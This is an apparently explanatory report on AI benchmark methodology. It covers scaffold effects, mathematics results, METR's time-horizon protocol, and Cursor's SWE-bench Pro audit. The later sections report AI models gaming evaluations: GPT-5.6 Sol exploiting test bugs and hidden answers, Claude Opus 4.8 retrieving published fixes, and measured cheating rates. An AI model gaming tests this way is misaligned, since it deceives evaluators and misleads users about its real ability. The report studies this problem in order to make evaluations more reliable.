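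For a controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks on the model's work and no compression of old messages. The full scaffold had all of these and could return to an earlier state after an error. Two of the models in these two scaffolds give a table in which the order reverses:

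| | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 59.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4's lead | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.25 |

GPT-5.4 scored 2.5 points higher than GLM-5.1 in the minimal scaffold and 2.0 points lower in the full one. These differences nearly cancel when averaged, leaving GPT-5.4 ahead by only (2.5 − 2.0)/2 = 0.25 points. Two models that tied in both scaffolds would have much the same averages. The average therefore doesn't show the interaction, which is how much more one model gains from the better scaffold than the other does. GLM-5.1 gained 13.0 points and GPT-5.4 gained 8.5, so the interaction is 4.5 points.

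The table illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about these models. If the two runs of 100 tasks count as 200 independent attempts, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each score and about 7 for the interaction. Zhang and colleagues also report that two models swapped order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 swaps among three equally good models. Their other main result is that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models, but much of that difference arises because they chose models with similar scores and made the scaffolds deliberately unequal. There is better support for their finding that every model scored at least 8.5 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one.

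Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a larger reversal in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, which tests their company's own scaffold on 53 clinical tasks. When the models answered directly, Claude Fable 5 scored 52.94 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 60.7. In the scaffold, Fable 5 rose to 72.83 and Opus 4.8 slipped to 59.68. But Fable 5's median change per task was −1.46 points, and five tasks accounted for 12.83 points of its 19.89-point average gain. Fable 5's safeguards also pass some requests to Opus 4.8, so the scores labelled Fable 5 do not come from that model alone.

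### How well scaffolds agree

Scaffold effects can be large without changing how models rank. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models' scores fell by 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in both scaffolds.

These figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which set out to vary models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. The project ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. To work with its system, a scaffold needs only one standard function that takes a task and returns an answer. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

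The ideal design would run every model in every scaffold on every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues could not do this, partly because many scaffolds suit only one kind of task. For example, a web-browsing scaffold is no use for programming puzzles. They list two scaffolds for four of the benchmarks and one for each of the others. They also had to discard a customer-service scaffold after an automated search of the logs showed that it had leaked test data.

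*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a study from October 2026, uses a later and larger release of this leaderboard to estimate how far scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. The measure, inter-scaffold reliability, works like the agreement between two examiners who mark the same candidates. For two scaffolds drawn at random and tested on the same n tasks, it is

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + P + E/n)

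M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and T is the variance due to some models suiting some tasks. Both scaffolds share these differences. P is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds, and E is the unexplained variance. A value near 1 means the scaffolds would rank the models nearly the same way, and a value near 0 means the ranking in one scaffold is almost useless for predicting the ranking in the other. A loss that affects all models equally, like the 34 points above, does not enter the formula.

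The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in scientific papers. With many tasks, the terms divided by n become small and ρ approaches M/(M + P). At 0.151, P would then be more than five times M, so the choice of scaffold would affect the ranking more than lasting differences between the models.

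Both values are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals do not overlap, so agreement probably does differ between these two benchmarks, although they have the lowest and highest values of the nine. Adding tasks would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing more scaffolds would help more. The same data rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, with a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark, so a leaderboard can rank products reliably even if it is a poor guide to the models inside them.

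### What disclosure can and cannot fix

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a Harness Card describing the scaffold under seven headings: the sandbox and budgets, the tools and their error messages, what the model sees of its earlier work, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks on the model's output, and the permissions, including points where a human must approve an action. For ARC-AGI-3, the useful entries would be whether private reasoning is kept after each move, when the scaffold cuts or summarises the conversation, and how much effort and money the run used. ARC Prize already publishes its testing code, model settings, costs and game replays, and it labels each result with its scaffold.

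Publishing a card takes little work, lets others attempt the same test, and would reveal many unfair comparisons. But OpenAI disclosed the change of scaffold in a footnote, and journalists still repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. Scores from different scaffolds should not share a row unless each number is labeled. OpenAI's table could have had one row with Astra's 62.7% beside the other models' Standard scores, and another with Astra's 99.9% and blanks for the other models.

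A card also doesn't measure the effect of the differences it describes. It can state that Sol ran without retained reasoning, but not what Sol would have scored with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds, with everything else fixed, and counting how often the models' ranking reverses. This is the right remedy for comparisons between models, but it can be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,500 at list prices, nearly nine times the budget of the original Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Running two models once in each of two scaffolds would cost far less, but the error calculation above shows that such a small test can establish little when the models' scores are close.

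Even with full disclosure, a developer can try 20 scaffolds, publish a complete card for the best one and report a flattering score, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A fuller card would state how many scaffolds the developer tried and on which tasks it tuned them, but outsiders could not verify the number. They also cannot inspect what happens on the developer's servers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without telling customers or changing the model's name. Even ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that Astra carries between moves in the Provider Adapter, so only OpenAI can fully describe that scaffold.

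## Time, money and marking: AI on Olympiad and research mathematics

In mathematics, the problem can stay the same word for word while the solver gets more hours, more attempts or a more lenient marker. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and write out full proofs. A complete solution earns 7 points. Both models solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

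### How each company ran its test

OpenAI's team gave its model the problems at about 1 a.m., after the students had finished. Alexander Wei, who led the work, announced that the model had worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, his colleague Noam Brown said the system also used several agents in parallel. He declined to explain the technique, so outsiders don't know how many solutions the system produced for each problem or how it chose one. On the sixth problem, it used a lot of computation and returned "No answer".

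Two members of the team stayed up during the run. Sheryl Hsu checked that the systems stayed stable, while Wei read the model's partial work and later checked its proofs by hand. Neither described helping the model. OpenAI then hired former IMO medallists to mark the proofs. Three medallists marked each proof, and all three agreed every time.

Google DeepMind took part in the IMO's official arrangement for AI companies. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that their model read the official problem texts and finished within the time limit. It explored several solutions at once and could combine them before answering. The team had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on Olympiad questions. IMO coordinators marked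 the answers by the same criteria as the students' work.

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools | None, and no internet | Not stated |
| Reference material | None | Earlier solutions and general hints |
| Choice of answer | Parallel agents, method undisclosed | Parallel solutions, number undisclosed |
| Markers | Three former medallists, hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |

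Google DeepMind has the better evidence that its proofs were correct, because the company did not choose the markers. But neither set of markers could check how the model had produced the proofs. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed Google DeepMind's score, but The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) reported him as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing and any human involvement. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader recalled company staff with laptops asking graders to mark a model's solutions on the spot. The grader wanted someone outside the companies to set and publish the conditions of such tests.

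### Tao's altered Olympiad

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded with a thought experiment, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces in full. A national team at the IMO has six students and an adult leader, who may not help during the exam. Tao imagined the leader changing the format:

- The students get several days for each problem, or sit in a machine that speeds up time so that months pass for them during the exam.
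- The leader rewrites the problems in a form that the students find easier.
- The students may use computer algebra, textbooks or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their dead ends.
- The leader suggests promising approaches and steers students away from hopeless ones.
- Each student hands in a solution, and the leader submits only the best.
- If no solution is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and nobody records that it took part.

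The students still write every proof, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competitors had controlled the test. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest, and added that he was not referring to any specific result.

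Several of his alterations describe real tests. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. The company's 2025 model scored only 7 points more, but this understates the progress because it read the problems as written and had hours instead of days. The time machine resembles parallel computing, which lets a model do far more work in four and a half hours than one student can, so giving both the same time limit does not equalize the amount of work they can do.

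*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they change little. It says that almost any high-school student would still score zero with most of this help, and that an AI system can also run many processes at once in ordinary use. This is a good reply if the question is whether AI can write Olympiad proofs at all, since no amount of extra time would get most people to 35 points. It doesn't help rank the two models, because their equal scores came from different hints, different markers and unknown amounts of computing.

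### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each announced a perfect score on that month's Olympiad problems. Only 7 of the 666 students in Shanghai got a perfect score. According to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, companies received the problems after the students took the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention during testing and that the organisers graded the solutions.

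These rules would be an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI set its own conditions and hired its own markers. But NDTV's report relies on company statements and includes no confirmation of either score from the organisers. It also omits the length of the time limit and any details of tools, computing or the number of attempts. Even official marking would show only that the submitted proofs were correct, as it did for Google DeepMind in 2025.

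Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other AI systems and reported 42 points for each. NDTV does not mention who marked the answers. If the scores are right, the Olympiad can no longer distinguish between the leading models, however carefully the organisers control the test conditions.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

AI systems are further from a perfect score on research problems than on Olympiad problems, and their results depend more on the budget. By 2026 AI systems had solved several open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the companies behind the most impressive results had disclosed little about how they got them. In a lecture that year, Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski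 and Bloom (2026) set out to run a controlled test. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting.

A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It works alone in a container with no network access, using mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. One full pass therefore costs at most

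68 × $300 = $20,400

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's score of 3% has a standard error of about 2 points, which alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the others. Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence, because Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, never for more than $271, while each of the other models failed on both.

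Some attempts in the official run exceeded the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and the attempts recorded as reaching the limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the actual prices. Astra had also disproved a third conjecture, but they removed that solution from the score because it had cost $405.

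This correction makes the comparison with other models fair, but it can't recreate the intended test. When Astra had spent $300 at actual prices, its budget tool showed only about $160 spent, and it planned its work around that figure. A model shown that its budget was almost gone might have tried a shorter proof. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this and preferred the correction to discarding the run. They also put the cost of the run at roughly $20,000, which fits only if each attempt is counted at no more than $300. By their own figures, actual spending was between $36,000 and $38,000.

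### What the larger sum bought

Epoch AI made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, and the computing cost more than $220,000. The total appears to include the official run, because the table of successful attempts includes that run's solutions.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
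|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The number of attempts, the money per attempt and the agent settings all changed between the two totals, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one change. Adamczewski and Bloom's counts imply about 199 completed attempts, or nearly three per conjecture, at an average of roughly $1,100. Every solution of the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so repeating the official test at its original limit might never have produced them. But Astra failed in all 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures, despite the extra money.

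The cost of a solution depends just as much on which runs are counted. Two solutions for $20,400 cost about $10,000 each, and five for $220,000 cost $44,000 each. The second figure includes repeat solutions of problems Astra had already solved, so it overstates what a mathematician who stopped after the first success would pay. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the benchmark score at 3% and labels the other attempts outside the protocol.

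Epoch AI later applied the same rule to work by other people. By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of the solutions came from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The page lists outside solutions without adding them to any model's score. These solutions can still affect later tests, since a new model may have been trained on them. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

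### OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch AI's

An undisclosed computing budget contributed to an earlier disagreement over scores on the original FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25%, using a large amount of computing for each problem. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and measured about 10%.

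Epoch AI suggested that the 15-point gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, allowed more computing or tested on a different selection of problems. ARC Prize also reported that the o3 OpenAI released was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and no published test separates their effects. Both scores could be accurate, but a customer using the released model at normal settings would not have got 25%.

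### How many tries, and who picks the winner

More computing often means more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance of at least one success in ten. A company could truthfully report either 10% or 65% for that problem, but the ten attempts behind the second figure cost ten times as much to run as a single attempt.

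The formula applies to a single problem, and it misleads when p is an average over many. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest part of the original set, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs. If every problem had the same 12.5% chance, the two runs together should have solved about 11. They solved 8, because both runs solved four of the same problems. The runs also used different set-ups, which would normally make them overlap less. A model tends to do well on a few problems and almost never solve most of the others, as Astra did with the Erdős conjectures.

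Gains from extra attempts therefore shrink sooner than the formula predicts from an average score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, written when GPT-5 was new, reports 32 runs of that model and concludes that 100 more would not solve many more problems.

Having a correct answer among ten is useful only if something can pick it out. In the example above, choosing at random brings the 65% back down to 10%. In Lean, the proof checker identifies correct proofs reliably and with little computation, so an evaluator can fairly count success in any attempt as long as the budget covers all of them. An Olympiad proof in ordinary language needs a reader who can spot subtle mistakes. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes a common method in which a model writes several solutions and then grades them itself, and compares this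 to students who work separately and then meet to submit the best answer.

If the same model does the grading, its judgment is part of the ability under test, and the computing it uses counts toward the compute budget. If a mathematician picks the answer, the evaluator should report that choice as human help. What the judge knows also matters, because anyone with the official solution can choose far better than the model's users could on a new problem. The medallists OpenAI hired would have affected the score very differently if they had read ten proofs of each problem and submitted the best. Nothing in the team's account suggests that they did, but only a record of every solution produced could rule it out.

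Lean removes the need for a human judge, but it requires the model to translate its proof into formal code as well as find it. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem, its written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to formalize a known result missing from the Lean library. A model could find a correct proof of one of the 68 conjectures and still run out of money before finishing the translation, so the 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability.

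First Proof tests AI on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could try any system, and the organisers could not check whether people had helped, as Nature reported. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help. Thirty human referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and did not know which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one referee passed at least one answer. Because that count combines all four systems and requires only one referee's pass, a single system may well have solved fewer than seven.

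## Which runs count: METR's protocol and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

After the runs finish, an evaluator has to decide which ones count. A crash in the set-up can hide a model's ability, and an agent that finds a copy of the answer can seem more capable than it is. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, published rules for handling set-up failures. In June 2026, it found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that three ways of counting the same runs gave results of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

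### The 2024 protocol

METR wrote its example protocol to test whether a model could do serious harm by completing whole projects without human help, for instance after a thief had stolen its weights. It wanted a small team to be able to finish the test in about a month for a few million dollars. The procedure has four steps:

1. Improve the agent on a set of development tasks, through further training, better prompts and a better scaffold.
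2. Run the improved agent on a separate set of test tasks.
3. Score each run by the rules for that task.
4. Combine the scores into one number.

METR suggested using its public tasks for development and its private tasks for the test, to keep the two sets separate. Each test task gets a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it.

The number of runs depends on the decision at stake. Suppose a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a danger threshold, but the confidence interval after one run of every task still includes that threshold. The developer must then either repeat the full set of tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as above it. Stopping as soon as the interval falls below the threshold favours lucky results, so METR also asks for a statistical correction.

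Someone then reads the transcript of every run that got less than full marks and works out why the agent failed. The pattern of results can also reveal faults. Agents should succeed less often as tasks get harder. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task suggest a problem such as ambiguous instructions or an agent that sometimes crashes.

To combine the scores, METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes, and each level's tasks take four times as long as those of the level before, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The average success rates at all levels add up to a number L, which gives a time horizon in hours:

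H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, then zero for the two longest levels. They add up to 3.34, and 4^3.34 is about 102 minutes, or 1.7 hours.

This number describes the model as tested, but other people may later improve the model with more training or better software. METR therefore tells evaluators to adjust the score upwards before they compare it with a threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the developer's plans. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights has to allow for further training by anyone who downloads them. METR offered no general formula. As a deliberately cautious rule, it judged that a horizon below one hour made a catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. Models soon passed that mark. By a later method of calculation, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete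 Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

### Sorting the failures

METR (2024) issued separate elicitation guidelines for the work on development tasks. The guidelines divide an agent's failures into three kinds by how easily someone could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do if it occurs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Repair it and run the task again, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success |
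| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

A failure is spurious if it is unrelated to underlying ability and can be removed by a small repair that works on nearly every task. By contrast, a fix for a tradeoff may help on one task and hurt on another. For example, an agent that stops checking its work would finish the long task in the table but make more mistakes on other tasks.

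Some spurious failures come from the model's habits. METR counts refusals on ethical grounds among these, because someone who stole the model could remove them with a little training. To tell a bad habit from a real weakness, an evaluator can check whether an attentive person without special knowledge would notice the mistake and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. Training could correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but a model that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates the difficulty probably lacks judgement.

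Evaluators may stop improving the agent once they have addressed the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one.

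METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. At the time, it had not completed a full evaluation using this method or shown experimentally that the three kinds of failure are distinct.

### How a wrong label moves the score

Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds 50 times, fails 30 times because it lacks the ability, and is interrupted by a fault in the set-up 20 times. An evaluator who counts the interrupted runs as failures reports a 50% success rate. One who counts them as successes, which the guidelines allow, reports 70%. If the evaluator fixes the fault and repeats those runs, and the agent succeeds at the same rate as in the other 80, the result is 62.5%. In this example, counting the interrupted runs as failures understates the agent's ability by 12.5 points, and counting them as successes overstates it by 7.5. METR acknowledges both risks in its overview of the 2024 material.

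Counting an interrupted run as a success makes sense if the fault occurred after the agent finished the work, for example if the grading program crashed on a correct answer. It makes much less sense if the agent refused at the first step, because it never attempted the rest of the task. Running the task again takes more resources but gives an actual result instead of a guess.

The 2024 guidelines mainly address developers who want a low score because a high one could bring restrictions. Evaluators therefore must not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat to lower the total, and METR treats a much lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. If a task was passed spuriously, for example because of a faulty grading program, an evaluator may alter and repeat it only if the software has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become significantly easier.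 These limits keep a developer from explaining away an alarming result. They do less to restrain a developer that wants a high score to advertise, because most of the corrections the guidelines encourage raise the score.

### What METR does now

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents METR's results and describes its current routine. Staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but staff often restart some because machines break down or a task needs repair. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that look like cheating, and several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. The process usually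 takes at least one or two weeks.

METR still uses separate development tasks and repairs spurious failures, but it now also searches for passes that the agent did not earn. By June 2025, it was reporting increasingly clear cases of AI systems cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. An agent can't pass such a task by exploiting a faulty grading program, but the researchers' standards become another test condition.

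### From runs to hours

METR no longer adds up success rates by level. It now estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the runs. To measure the difficulty of most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write the curve is

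p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting program chooses the h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness of the drop in success as tasks get longer depends on b. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people.

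Results on a few long tasks can greatly change the estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% success. Suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 8.5 hours. If the agent solved 60% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the curve would cross 50% at about 50 hours. The 20-point gain on the longest tasks multiplies the horizon by about six and puts it well beyond the length of any task in the test. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, the task set it was using in mid-2026.

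The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in that set, and used estimates for the rest. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates the times. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, so the trend is more reliable than the number of hours for any one model.

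### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and OpenAI gave METR access to the model's private reasoning. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its usual scaffold. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

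| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Scoring rules mattered less for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4, if an AI-written news item by Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, is correct. It reports a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating runs count as successes.

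Discarding the runs produced the widest interval, because Sol had cheated so often on several of the long tasks that no runs of them remained. These tasks were the best suited to finding the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours, and even under the standard rule the interval extends far past that. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. In August 2026 its public list of time horizons still did not include Sol, in keeping with its policy of publishing only estimates it has confidence in.

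METR could not judge from the three horizons whether Sol was dangerous, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

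### What each rule measures

To see how the three rules differ, suppose an agent attempts one task ten times. It solves the task without cheating three times, fails without cheating four times and cheats three times.

If cheating counts as failure, the score is 3/10, or 30%. This is how often the agent completes the task within the rules, which a customer needs to know if a cheated result is worthless to them.

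If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the score is 3/7, or 43%. This is a fair estimate of ability only if the agent would have done equally well in the other three runs without cheating. An evaluator makes the same assumption when dropping runs that an operator stopped for safety. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the discarded runs would mostly have been failures, and 43% is too high.

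If cheating counts as success, the score is 6/10, or 60%. This is how often the agent passes by any means. It could be useful for studying how easily agents defeat a grading program, but it is a poor measure of the skill the task was written to test.

If the agent had done the three remaining runs honestly, it could have solved anywhere from none to all of them, so its honest score would be between 30% and 60%. METR's lowest and highest estimates similarly bound Sol's ability, but the range is too wide to be very useful. The range is also valid only if the reviewers found all the cheating. Any cheating they missed still counts as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

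An evaluator should choose the rule for which runs count before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company could choose the 270-hour estimate to advertise Sol, or the 11.3-hour estimate to avoid a safety threshold. METR's standard rule already existed and gave the lowest estimate, so METR did not choose that estimate to suit the result. METR also published the other two estimates, which let readers see how much the result depended on the rule.

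The protocol must also define cheating and give the agent that definition. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can both affect how often a model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (October 2026) reports that Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the cheating test CheatBench, said instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep a model from cheating. On CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% probability of cheating, the lowest of any model, while Grok has 78%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1% in tests by the security company Gray Swan, so a model's cheating rate depends on the test. The discard rule is also a bad basis for comparing models when their rates differ as much as they do on CheatBench, because it could remove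 about a tenth of one model's runs and three quarters of another's.

### Closing the loophole: Cursor's audit

An evaluator who finds a loophole can also close it and run the tasks again. METR's 2024 guidelines permit this when the fault is a clear bug, but METR reported no such re-run for Sol. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, did such a re-run in 2026 for SWE-bench Pro, where an agent with internet access can often look up the published fixes, as it can for SWE-bench Verified.

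Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Opus 4.8 Max), without showing it which runs had passed. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Most of the fixes came from the web, and some from later versions of the project that the test's makers had left in the container. Cursor then removed those later versions, blocked network access except for downloads of standard software packages, and ran the benchmark again.

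| Model | Published fixes within reach | Access closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 points |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If each score comes from one run of 731 tasks, the standard error of a change is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the two large drops.

The audit also shows that marking every cheating run as a failure can greatly understate an agent's ability. If the audited runs are the ones that produced the 87.1% score, only 37% of those successes came without cheating, and the standard METR rule would have reduced the score to 0.37 × 87.1 = 32%. When the agent could not look up the fixes, it scored 73%, so it could evidently solve many of the problems whose answers it had looked up. Sol's time horizon without cheating may likewise be well above 11.3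 hours, but METR's tasks are different, and Sol may have cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise do.

Some of the 14.1 points may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain notes that the agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Cursor has a commercial interest in this evidence that public benchmarks are unreliable. It sells coding agents, and the same post recommends tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor also published figures that make its own model, Composer 2.5, look worse. Among 18 combinations of model and effort setting tested on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, closing access moved Composer 2.5 from ninth place to last. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth, though its score barely changed.

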